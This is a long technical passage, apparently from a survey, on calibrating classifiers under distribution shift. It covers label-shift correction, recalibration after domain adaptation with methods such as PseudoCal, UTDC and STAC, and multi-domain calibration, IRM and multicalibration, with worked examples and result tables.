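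In the most severe CIFAR-10 shifts, with 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected scaling, the mean squared error of the class weights was 0.0021 for LEIP, 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, the errors rose to 0.0126, 0.0141 and 0.0053 respectively, so LEIP also depends on good source calibration. Zhang and colleagues write that LEIP consistently outperforms EM, but it did slightly worse than EM on MNIST after temperature scaling.

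They did not measure calibration on the target either. They found that correcting the scores under severe shift slightly raised accuracy but lowered average recall, which is the share of each class's examples that the classifier recognises, averaged over classes. A classifier with correct probabilities will also predict a class less often when it becomes rare, so the drop in recall is not evidence of miscalibration.

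### When the inputs within a class also change

A new scanner can break the label shift assumption that all of these methods make. Suppose half of the patients are still sick, but the scanner makes signs of disease fainter, so 60% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones now get the high score. The overall share of high scores falls from 50% to 35%. EM and the confusion matrix method both treat this fall as a drop in prevalence, which they estimate to be 25%.

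| Original score | Share actually sick | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The correction increases the errors in the two scores from 0.06 and 0.11 to 0.29 and 0.23. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting only if a likelihood-ratio test finds a significant change in the proportions, but the test makes the same assumption as the correction. With 1,000 patients, its statistic would be about 91, above the 1% threshold of 6.6, so the correction would still be applied. Labeling 20 patients with the high score would expose the error, since about 17 would be sick and the corrected scores predict 11.

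*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption that the feature distribution within each class stays fixed. It divides each class into unknown subclasses whose proportions can change. This could handle a rise in severe cases relative to mild ones, but not a scanner that changes the appearance of every case.

LaSCal can still help when the inputs change along with the class proportions. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on target sets with balanced classes, using photographs from new camera locations and reviews by new users. On the reviews, the average error was 6.6 with a source temperature, 3.3 with HeadToTail and 3.2 with LaSCal. On the photographs, it was 17.5 with a source temperature and 14.4 with LaSCal, but only 6.9 with isotonic regression, which was fitted to source labels without using the target data.

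## Domain-adaptation experiments: recalibrating from an unlabeled target set

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source images and unlabeled target images together to make it more accurate on the target, but it often worsens the network's calibration. In *Pseudo-Calibration*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) tracked one network while adapting it from the artworks in Office-Home to the clip art. Between 50 and 1,000 training steps, its accuracy on the clip art rose from 37% to 49%, while its ECE rose from 12% to 22%.

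### Why adaptation causes overconfidence

Many adaptation methods reward a network for being certain about target images. One way is entropy minimisation, which adds the entropy of each target prediction to the training loss. For two classes whose logits differ by $t$, the entropy and its slope are

$$H(t)=-\sigma(t)\log\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)\log\sigma(-t),\qquad \frac{dH}{dt}=-t\,\sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t)$$

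The formula does not include the true label. The slope and $t$ have opposite signs, so lowering the entropy always pushes $t$ away from zero and confidence toward 1.

Further training on pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions on target images, has the same effect. Suppose a network is right on 70% of a group of images and reports a confidence of 0.7 for all of them. Raising the confidence to 0.99 lowers the pseudo-label loss from 0.36 to 0.01 and the entropy from 0.61 to 0.06, but raises the NLL on the true labels from 0.61 to 1.39.

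Accuracy can still improve, because a network can also become more certain by moving its decision boundary out of crowded regions. If the classes form separate clusters, this corrects some predictions. How much confidence rises depends on the adaptation method. Hu and colleagues tested ATDOC, which uses pseudo-labels, and BNM, which directly rewards confident and varied predictions, on 12 Office-Home shifts. Both reached about 68% accuracy, but the average ECE was 11.8% for ATDOC and 26.8% for BNM.

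Pseudo-labels are no better for choosing a temperature. Every prediction agrees with its own pseudo-label, so the fitted temperature is close to zero and every confidence becomes 1. The ECE then equals the error rate. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a network adapted from ImageNet photographs to sketches had an accuracy of 34.3% and an ECE of 34.7%. Fitting a temperature to its pseudo-labels raised the ECE to 65.7%.

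### PseudoCal: making errors that resemble the real ones

Choosing a temperature requires wrong predictions as well as right ones. Mozafari, Siqueira Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, explain this by setting the derivative of the NLL to zero. At the best temperature,

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\sum_i\sum_k \hat p_{ik}(T)\,z_{ik}$$

so the logits of the true classes have the same total as the logits that the network's probabilities lead one to expect. Correct predictions pull the temperature down and wrong ones generally pull it up. If every prediction in a two-class problem has a logit difference of 2 and 73% are right, the two pulls balance at a temperature of 2.

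Mozafari and colleagues tried to replace the missing labels with weights. Their loss counts each target input fully toward its predicted class and partly toward other classes that come close. Setting the weights requires knowing the class proportions, which they assume are the same in the source and target data.

Hu and colleagues instead create labelled images on which the network makes mistakes. Their method, PseudoCal, works as follows:

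1. Run the adapted network on the target images and record the predicted classes.
2. Pair images that have different predicted classes and blend their pixels, with a weight of 0.65 on one image and 0.35 on the other.
3. Label each blend with the predicted class of the heavier image.
4. Run the network on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.
5. Use that temperature for the original target images.

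For example, a blend of 65% "chair" and 35% "lamp" gets the label "chair". If the network classifies it as a lamp, that counts as an error and pushes the temperature up.

The idea relies on the cluster assumption, that a network is usually right about images far from its decision boundary and often wrong about images near it. Images far from the boundary should therefore keep their predicted class after blending, while those near it should often lose theirs. Hu and colleagues compared blends with the true labels in nine tasks, and results on the blends only loosely matched whether the network was right about the real images. When the network was right about the heavier image, it classified the blend "correctly" 44% to 75% of the time. When it was wrong about the heavier image, it got the blend "wrong" 52% to 77% of the time. These figures imply that accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points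 lower on the blends than on the real images across all nine tasks. The network also tends to be less confident on blends, which may be why the temperature still comes out about right.

The table gives Hu and colleagues' average ECE on four datasets, each with six adaptation methods. In VisDA, models adapt from computer renderings to photographs. DomainNet covers photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches.

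| Method | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 17.0% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| Source temperature | 9.5% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| CPCS | 17.1% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 8.8% |
| TransCal | 10.3% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 13.2% | 8.2% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| PseudoCal | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Oracle temperature | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

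PseudoCal also improved NLL, so its advantage on ECE did not come merely from flattening the predictions. On one DomainNet shift with a transformer network, it lowered the NLL from 1.959 to 1.870, about nine tenths of the improvement from the oracle temperature. It also needs no source data, so it can be used when a hospital can share a network but not its patients' scans.

The method fails when the predictions are too poor to form meaningful clusters. In the Office-Home run described above, the network was 11% accurate after ten training steps, and PseudoCal raised its ECE from 7.7% to 34.9%. A different network for ImageNet sketches was 22% accurate and still had an ECE of 47.8% after PseudoCal, compared with 5.9% at the oracle temperature. PseudoCal can also worsen calibration that is already fairly good, as on one group of Office-31 shifts, where it raised the ECE from 4.6% to 6.6%.

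PseudoCal cannot detect a change in what the labels mean. In the earlier example of a new virus that looks like bacterial pneumonia, the misdiagnosed X-rays lie far from the decision boundary, so PseudoCal would choose the same temperature whether or not the virus had arrived.

### Combining an easy and a hard calibrator

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, also start from the balance of right and wrong predictions, which they treat as a measure of a dataset's difficulty. They fit one calibrator on ordinary source data and another on a much harder labeled set, then take a weighted average of the two outputs, with weights that depend on how difficult the unlabeled target set appears to be.

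In the blood-test example, such an average can come close to the correct probability. The easy calibrator has a temperature of 1. Suppose the hard one comes from a laboratory with four times the original variance, so its temperature is 4. For a patient with $x=1$ at the laboratory with twice the variance, the calibrators give 0.88 and 0.62, and a weight of 0.42 on the easy one produces the correct 0.73. At $x=2$, the same weight gives 0.84 where 0.88 is correct. The error is small, but finding that weight requires a good estimate of difficulty, which is hard to get without labels.

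### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

A more direct approach is to estimate the target accuracy and choose a temperature that fits it. Luo and colleagues had shown that the true accuracy is often enough for a good temperature. Penso and Goldberger replace it with an estimate and add some detail about individual confidence levels. They sort the source and target predictions by confidence into equal-sized bins, and assume that accuracy changes by the same ratio in every bin:

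$$\hat A_{\text{target},m}=A_{\text{source},m}\cdot\frac{\hat A_{\text{target}}}{A_{\text{source}}}$$

The method, called UTDC, then searches for the temperature that brings the target's mean confidence in each bin closest to this estimate.

Penso and Goldberger compared three ways to estimate the accuracy:

- The regression method distorts the source images in 50 ways, measures how far each distorted set lies from the original in the network's features, and fits a line that predicts accuracy from this distance.
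- The threshold method, by Garg and colleagues, finds the confidence level that the network exceeds on source images as often as it is right. The share of target predictions above that level is the estimated target accuracy.
- The projection method trains a new network on the target's pseudo-labels and measures how much its parameters differ from the original's.

On Office-Home, the estimates of target accuracy were off by 3.3, 5.1 and 6.3 percentage points on average. The regression method had the most accurate estimates and the best calibration. On the nine shifts where a source temperature left a calibration error of 16.7%, UTDC left 7.9%, and using the exact target accuracy would have left 7.2%. UTDC also reduced the average NLL from 2.18 with a source temperature to 1.95, close to the 1.92 achieved with target labels.

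UTDC can choose a bad temperature even when given the exact target accuracy. With another adaptation method, on the shift from product pictures to ordinary photographs, the calibration error was 10.9% with a source temperature, 18.6% with UTDC, 12.6% with UTDC and the exact accuracy, and 1.2% with target labels. A likely cause is the assumption that the ratio of target to source accuracy is the same in every bin, which can fail even in simple cases. At the noisier blood-test laboratory, the overall ratio is 0.90. With 15 bins, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for the most confident predictions, but the true figure is about 97%. For the least confident predictions, it gives 48%, which is below chance, instead of about 52%.

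Matching only the overall average, without any bins, has a more basic limit. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.7, of which 90 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the method would leave the temperature at 1, yet every prediction is off by 0.2. In general,

$$\Bigl|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}$$

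The left-hand side is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, which is a lower bound on the ECE. Closing the gap lowers this bound to zero but does not limit how large the ECE can be. If the temperature is set so that mean confidence matches an estimated accuracy, the ECE is at least as large as the error in that estimate. For example, an estimate that is 10 points too high gives an ECE of at least 10%.

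### STAC on synthetic and real graphs

Bahi tested this approach on graph neural networks. When one slope describes the whole shift, a single temperature is enough, and the target accuracy determines it. Bahi's method, STAC, estimates that accuracy in two ways. The first is the threshold method. The second is to run the network several times with small changes to the nodes' features and links, and measure the share of predictions that agree between runs. STAC takes the lower estimate and sets the temperature so that mean confidence equals it.

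This worked fairly well on synthetic graphs. When Bahi added noise to the features and accuracy fell to 61%, the ECE was 0.203 without recalibration, 0.191 with a source temperature, 0.100 with STAC and 0.024 with the oracle temperature. On the five real graphs described earlier, STAC was worse than no recalibration every time:

| Graph | No recalibration | Source temperature | STAC | Oracle temperature |
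|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

A good temperature existed for every graph, and Bahi attributes STAC's failure to overestimated accuracy. On amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38. Any temperature that makes mean confidence match this estimate must leave an ECE of at least 0.43, and the measured ECE was 0.432.

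Both of STAC's accuracy estimates can be too high. The agreement-based estimate is too high when the network makes the same mistakes in every run, because the runs still agree. The threshold-based estimate is too high when a shift makes wrong predictions more confident, as at the noisier blood-test laboratory. On the original data, 84% of predictions are correct, so the method sets its threshold at about 0.66, the confidence that 84% of predictions exceed. At the noisier laboratory, 86% exceed that threshold, so the method estimates an accuracy of 86% when the true figure is 76%. Mean confidence there is already 86%, so relying on this estimate would leave the temperature at about 1 instead of raising it to 2.

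### Expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues work at each confidence level separately, which avoids the problem of matching only an average. Their expectation consistency loss turns the condition of the same name into a training penalty, which grows when inputs at the same confidence level have a different average chance of a correct prediction in source and target. For top-label calibration the steps are:

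1. Add a second output layer to the classifier. Using source labels, train it to estimate the probability $a(x)$ that the classifier's prediction for input $x$ is correct, and calibrate it on the source.
2. Sort source and target inputs by confidence into $B$ bins. The bins have soft edges, so an input belongs partly to several neighbouring bins and the loss changes smoothly.
3. Average the estimates of $a(x)$ in each bin, giving $\bar a^{\,s}_j$ for the source and $\bar a^{\,t}_j$ for the target, and compute
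$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{B}w_j\,\bigl|\bar a^{\,s}_j-\bar a^{\,t}_j\bigr|$$
where $w_j$ is the share of target inputs in bin $j$.
4. Add a multiple of $L$ to the usual classification loss and update the classifier.

Averages over a small batch are noisy, so the method keeps running averages for each bin. Versions for class-wise and canonical calibration replace $a(x)$ with the estimated class probabilities.

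In the earlier example, easy and hard X-rays both get a confidence of 0.8. The averages in that bin are 0.8 at the source hospital and 0.7 at the hospital with more hard images. Training can close this gap by lowering the confidence for hard images, which moves them to another bin.

The loss depends on the second output layer, which learns only from source labels. If that layer gave 0.8 to easy and hard images alike, both averages would be 0.8, leaving the loss nothing to correct. The layer can also be wrong about target images unlike any in the source, and there are no target labels to check it against. Dong and colleagues state that the method assumes covariate shift and does not cover label shift.

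Their main comparison uses three digit datasets. In each test, one dataset is the target and the other two together form the source. The table gives the ECE of LeNet-5, a small image network, averaged over ten runs. "Robust method" refers to the method by Wang, Liu and their co-authors that scales each input's logits by a density ratio.

| Method | Target SVHN | Target MNIST | Target USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
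| No recalibration | 61.9% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Source temperature | 61.3% | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| TransCal | 63.7% | 26.9% | 21.8% |
| PseudoCal | 52.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Robust method | 23.7% | 22.3% | 15.5% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Training with target labels | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Going from handwritten digits to SVHN's photographs of house numbers is by far the hardest of these shifts. A source temperature and TransCal did almost nothing there, and PseudoCal helped only a little. The two methods that retrain the classifier did much better, and they differed from each other by about as much as results varied between runs. An ECE of 21.5% is still too high to trust the confidences. On the easier shift to MNIST, PseudoCal came within a percentage point of the new loss without retraining.

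The last row comes from calibration training with target labels, not from an oracle temperature, so it is unclear whether PseudoCal picked a poor temperature on SVHN or whether no single temperature would have worked.

Dong and colleagues found smaller differences on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their loss had the lowest ECE of all the label-free methods for each of the 12 combinations of target and network, but always by less than one percentage point. For a large transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and applied to sketches, the ECE was 55.8% without recalibration, 53.7% with a source temperature, 32.7% with TransCal, 15.7% with PseudoCal and 12.9% with their loss. Their loss also improved class-wise calibration. On SVHN, it reduced LeNet-5's class-wise error from 15.8% to 5.9%, while PseudoCal reduced it to 12.7%.

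Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points in either direction, so calibration improved without a large loss of accuracy. But the comparisons do not include Brier score or NLL. Retraining can change how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions, and a lower ECE does not show whether that separation improved.

### Choosing settings without target labels

All of these methods have settings that affect the result, and the most important one in PseudoCal is the blending weight. In one Office-Home task, the ECE was 8.3% without recalibration and 3.7% with a weight of 0.65, but 23.1% with a weight of 0.51. Hu and colleagues needed target labels to find that values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, and they used 0.65 in all their main experiments. Using one value for every dataset is still a fairer test than tuning it for each, because most of the shifts did not influence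 the choice.

Dong and colleagues weight their loss to contribute about as much as the classification loss. They compared this rule with stronger and weaker weightings on one digit shift and one PACS shift, again using target labels to score the results. For accuracy-matched temperatures, Penso and Goldberger got better calibration with the regression estimator than with the threshold estimator on three datasets, but on VisDA the threshold estimator had the lower calibration error, 5.7% against 7.8%.

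Minimizing a method's own loss is a poor way to choose its settings. PseudoCal's loss on the blends is lowest when the blending weight is 1, because the blends are then the original images and every prediction matches its label. The resulting temperature makes every confidence 1. Similarly, the expectation consistency loss is zero if the second output layer gives every image the same estimate.

A better option is to choose settings on another shift with labels, for instance by treating one labelled source domain as the target, and then keep them fixed. This works to the extent that the stand-in shift resembles the real one. It also helps to test the method on held-out source images, with their labels hidden from it. A method that damages calibration there is unlikely to be safe on the target, though passing this test is only weak evidence that it will work under a large shift.

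A small labelled sample from the target is more informative than any of these. On amazon-ratings, labels for 50 randomly chosen nodes would have been enough to reject STAC's temperature, since an accuracy of 0.81 would mean about 40 correct predictions and an accuracy of 0.38 about 19.

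## Calibration across training domains as an invariance principle

The methods described so far that fit a correction to a particular target all need unlabeled inputs from it. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use no target data. They take labeled data from several source domains and look for a classifier that is calibrated in each of them, in the hope that it will also be calibrated in a new one.

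Suppose a score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of illness at one hospital and a 95% chance at another. If both hospitals have the same number of patients with this score, it is calibrated on their pooled data. But the model probably relies on a feature whose relation to illness differs between the two, such as a mark that one hospital's portable scanner leaves on images of very sick patients. At a third hospital, the chance of illness at a score of 0.9 could be almost anything. A feature is called spurious if its relation to the label varies between domains, and stable otherwise.

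### Invariant classifiers

For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class 1. The classifier is invariant over a set of domains if each output corresponds to the same frequency of class 1 in all of them:

$$\mathbb E_{e}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha]=\mathbb E_{e'}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha]$$

for any two domains $e$ and $e'$ and any output $\alpha$ that occurs in both. Multi-domain calibration also requires this common frequency to be $\alpha$ itself.

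Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every domain is invariant, because the frequency of class 1 at output $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ in each of them. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, replacing each output $\alpha$ with $g(\alpha)$, the common frequency of class 1 at that output, calibrates it in every domain. This never increases the squared error, because the average label at a given output is the best single prediction for those inputs. For example, a classifier whose probabilities are too low by 0.1 in every domain is invariant but miscalibrated, and adding 0.1 to each output corrects this.

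The lemma covers only the domains that supplied the labels. Whether calibration extends to a new domain depends on how domains can differ.

### A stable digit and an unstable colour

Colored MNIST is a standard test of this idea. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each label has a matching colour, red or green, but the image's colour disagrees with its label for 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

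Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two yes-or-no features, the digit's group and its colour. When both are positive in the first training domain, the probability of a positive label is $0.75\times0.9/(0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1)=0.96$. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Probability of a positive label | Training, 10% | Training, 20% | Test, 90% |
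|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour positive | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Digit positive, colour negative | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Digit positive, colour ignored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A classifier trained on equal amounts of data from the two training domains learns 0.94 for the first row and 0.35 for the second. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data and has an ECE of only 0.04 in each training domain, but in the test domain its ECE is 0.64 and its accuracy is 10%. A classifier that uses only the digit has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 75% in all three domains. Selecting for low ECE in each training domain would correctly choose the digit-only classifier, even though the colour-based one is more accurate on the pooled training data, at 85%.

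### How many domains are enough

Wald and colleagues prove that multi-domain calibration can remove spurious features in a linear-Gaussian model. The two classes have the same proportions in every domain. Within each class, the stable features follow the same Gaussian distribution in every domain. The $d$ spurious features are also Gaussian, but the difference between their class means, $\mu_i$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma_i$, depend on the domain $i$. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ domains whose parameters are in general position, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is therefore calibrated in any other domain that fits the model.

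The proof uses the calibration slope from the blood-test example. Let the classifier's log-odds be $t=w_s\cdot x_s+w_u\cdot x_u+b$, where $s$ marks the stable features and $u$ the spurious ones. Within each class $t$ is Gaussian, so the true log-odds are a linear function of $t$, with a slope equal to the difference between the class means of $t$ divided by its variance. Calibration requires a slope of 1 in every domain. With $m$ and $S$ for the stable features' mean difference and covariance, this gives

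$$w_s\cdot m+w_u\cdot\mu_i=w_s^{\top}Sw_s+w_u^{\top}\Sigma_iw_u$$

and therefore

$$w_u\cdot(\Sigma_iw_u-\mu_i)=w_s\cdot m-w_s^{\top}Sw_s$$

The right-hand side is the same for every domain, so if $w_u$ is not zero, all the vectors $\Sigma_iw_u-\mu_i$ must lie on a single hyperplane. General position rules this out for every nonzero $w_u$, so $w_u$ must be zero.

The number $2d$ comes from counting conditions. Any $d$ points in $d$ dimensions share a hyperplane, so each domain after the first $d$ adds a condition. Tuning the $d$ weights in $w_u$ could meet about $d$ such conditions, but with more than $2d$ domains it could meet them all only by coincidence.

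With one spurious feature, the theorem requires three training domains, and two may not be enough. Suppose half of the patients at every hospital are sick, and a stable feature has a variance of 1 and a mean difference of 1 between sick and healthy patients. A spurious feature has a mean difference and variance of 1 at the first hospital, and of 2 at the second. Adding the two features gives exactly the right log-odds at both hospitals, so a classifier that uses this sum is calibrated at both. At a third hospital, the spurious feature has a mean difference of −1 and a variance of 1. The mean differences of the two features then cancel, and predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right 50% of the time. Requiring calibration at the third hospital during training would have ruled out this classifier.

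The condition is hard to meet for image networks. If the last layer computes 20 spurious features, the theorem requires at least 41 domains. The PACS image collection has four domains, which leaves three for training when one is held out.

### Selecting, recalibrating and training with several domains

The simplest use of the principle is to choose between trained models. One measures ECE in each training domain, averages the results, and picks the model with the lowest average among those whose validation accuracy exceeds a threshold. The threshold excludes uninformative models, such as one that always predicts the base rate, but it can also exclude a model that relies on stable features. On Colored MNIST, a threshold of 80% would exclude the digit-only classifier and keep the one that relies on colour.

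Isotonic regression can adjust a finished model. The naive version pools held-out data from all training domains and fits one non-decreasing function $z$ to them. The robust version looks for the function with the smallest squared error in the worst domain:

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{e}\;\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}\bigl(z(f(x_i))-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Neither version can give different outputs to patients with the same score. Suppose every patient at the two hospitals from the opening example has a score of 0.9. The naive version leaves it at 0.9, which is off by 0.05 at both hospitals. The robust version changes it to 0.85, which is right at the first hospital but off by 0.10 at the second. It makes this change because squared error includes the randomness of the labels, which is greater at 85% than at 95%. The first hospital therefore has the larger squared error for any output above 0.5, and the worst-case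 error is smallest at 0.85, the correct output for that hospital.

CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) changes the classifier itself, by adding a calibration penalty for each domain to the training loss. Let $r_i$ be 1 minus the confidence if prediction $i$ is correct, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. The penalty for domain $e$ is

$$\frac1{n_e^2}\sum_{i,j\in e}r_i\,r_j\,\kappa(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)$$

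where $\kappa$ is close to 1 for two similar confidences and close to 0 for very different ones. For ten predictions made at 0.9, of which nine are correct, the $r_i$ sum to zero and so does the penalty. If only seven are correct, they sum to −2 and the penalty is $4/100=0.04$, the square of the 0.2 gap between confidence and accuracy. Unlike ECE, the penalty needs no bins and changes smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can reduce it.

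### Why the IRMv1 penalty can miss the stable feature

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the older approach to the same goal. It looks for features on which one final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Finding such features is computationally hard, so they also proposed an approximation, IRMv1. It multiplies the network's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared derivative of each domain's loss with respect to $w$. When the outputs are logits, multiplying by $w$ is the same as using a temperature of $1/w$. The penalty is therefore zero when a slight change of temperature would not lower the loss in any training domain.

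That is a weaker requirement than calibration. For squared error, with labels of −1 and 1 and an output $\varphi(x)$ on the same scale, the two conditions for domain $e$ are

$$\text{IRMv1: }\;\mathbb E_e\bigl[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)\bigr]=0,\qquad\text{calibration: }\;\mathbb E_e[Y\mid\varphi(X)=v]=v\ \text{ for every }v$$

The first is a single average, in which overconfidence at one output can cancel underconfidence at another.

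Kamath and colleagues found such a case in a variant of the two-feature problem where only 10% of labels disagree with the digit, and the colour disagrees with 20% of labels in one training domain and 25% in the other. The table converts their solutions to probabilities and adds the resulting ECE. The middle row shows the classifier with the lowest training loss among those with an IRMv1 penalty of zero.

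| Classifier | Both positive | Digit positive, colour negative | ECE, 20% | ECE, 25% | ECE, test (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Digit only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three classifiers make the same predictions and are right 90% of the time in every domain, so accuracy would not distinguish them. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ordinary training does and is worse calibrated in every domain, including its two training domains. A calibration penalty in each training domain would detect the problem. Adding training domains would not help IRMv1 if the colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time in each.

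The failure was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on this version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. On the original version, IRMv1 did much better than ordinary training, but when they chose its settings using only the training domains, it did worse than a model that ignores its input. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test domain to help choose the settings.

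### Multicalibration with domains as groups

Multicalibration requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once. For every weighting function $h$ in a chosen family and every output $v$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[h(X)\,(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\bigr]=0$$

If $h$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, the multicalibration condition requires calibration among women. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) let $h$ depend on the label as well as the input. If $h(x,y)=p_e(x,y)/p(x,y)$, where $p$ is the pooled distribution and $p_e$ is the distribution of domain $e$, the condition requires calibration in domain $e$. Multi-domain calibration is therefore a special case of multicalibration.

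Their version of the equivalence with invariance also covers approximately calibrated classifiers. If the squared multicalibration error is at most $\alpha$, adjusting the outputs can lower the squared error in each training domain by at most $2\sqrt\alpha$, or 0.02 for $\alpha=0.0001$. The bound in the other direction weakens as the smallest domain's share of the data shrinks, so a larger calibration error could go undetected in a hospital with few patients.

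Wu and colleagues also prove that the functions $h$ that satisfy the condition for a given classifier form a linear space, so sums and multiples of them satisfy it too. It follows that a classifier calibrated in the training domains is calibrated in any target whose distribution is a weighted sum of theirs, even if some weights are negative. This explains why two domains are enough for Colored MNIST. The probability of each combination of digit, colour and label changes linearly with the rate at which colour and label disagree, so

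$$p_{90\%}=8\,p_{20\%}-7\,p_{10\%}$$

Any classifier calibrated in both training domains must therefore be calibrated in the test domain.

The same equation shows that near-perfect calibration in the training domains guarantees little if the target lies far outside their range. Errors in the two training domains are multiplied by 8 and 7, and if they have opposite signs they add up, so an error can grow 15-fold. This happens to the colour-based classifier, whose ECE of 0.043 in each training domain becomes $15\times0.043=0.64$ in the test domain.

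To obtain such classifiers, Wu and colleagues propose MC-Pseudolabel, which works on a finished model as follows:

1. Train a second model to predict the domain of each example from its input and label.
2. Group the training examples by the first model's output.
3. Within each group, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the domain probabilities.
4. Use the regression's predictions as new labels, and retrain the first model on them using only the inputs.
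5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the regressions stop improving on the model's own predictions.

If an output means the same thing in every domain, the regression makes no correction. Wu and colleagues prove that if the procedure stops for this reason, the result is approximately multicalibrated. Their proof that the procedure converges covers only Gaussian data.

### One source and many unseen targets

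Multicalibration can also help when there is only one source domain, provided that the shift is a covariate shift. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, study how to draw valid conclusions about many target populations from one labelled source. Instead of estimating importance weights for a known target, they prepare for a whole family of possible weights in advance. If a model satisfies

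$$\mathbb E_p\bigl[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\bigr]=0$$

for the target's true weights $w$, its average prediction on the target equals the average outcome there. A survey statistician could thus fit one model and use it for several regions without refitting it to each. As *HappyMap* (2023) explains, the guarantee is good if the true weights belong to the chosen family. Otherwise the model only competes with the best weights in that family.

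Like matching confidence to overall accuracy, matching this average does not ensure calibration. Calibration on the target requires the equation to hold separately at each output, which full multicalibration provides. The theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* mentioned earlier covers the average too.

The constants in the theory's accuracy guarantee are far from practical. Wu and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model with $m$ distinct outputs comes within $3\gamma$ of the lowest possible squared error under covariate shift if its multicalibration error is at most $\gamma^6/256m^2$. For ten outputs and $\gamma=0.1$, the multicalibration error would have to be at most about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, and the model's squared error could still be 0.3 above the lowest possible, while always answering 0.5 to a yes-or-no question gives a squared error of only 0.25.

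Like importance weighting, multicalibration with weights that depend only on the inputs cannot correct for a conditional shift. The only evidence of such shifts comes from domains in which the relation between inputs and labels has already changed, so Wu and colleagues let the weights depend on labels.

### Evidence from held-out domains

Wald and colleagues report that training or adjusting models for multi-domain calibration improved their performance on unseen domains, on Colored MNIST and on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts. Their WILDS tables give accuracy on the unseen domains but not calibration. These accuracy results support the claim that the method discourages spurious features, but they do not show that its probabilities can be trusted at a new hospital.

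Wu and colleagues ran CLOvE on two regression tasks. The first was predicting income from US census data for people in new occupations. The second was predicting wealth from satellite images of new countries, with urban and rural areas as the domains. Income scores are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. Wealth scores are correlations between predicted and true values in whichever kind of area the model did worse, so higher is better.

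| Method | Income error | Wealth correlation | Wealth correlation, settings chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

CLOvE clearly beat ordinary training on income. On wealth it did better only when target labels were used to choose its settings, and the differences there are smaller than the standard errors of 0.06 to 0.09. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the strength of CLOvE's penalty, whose best value depends on the target shift. Models trained on target data reached 0.332 and 0.71, so none of the methods recovered most of the performance lost to the shift. The scores measure how close predictions are to the outcomes, not calibration.

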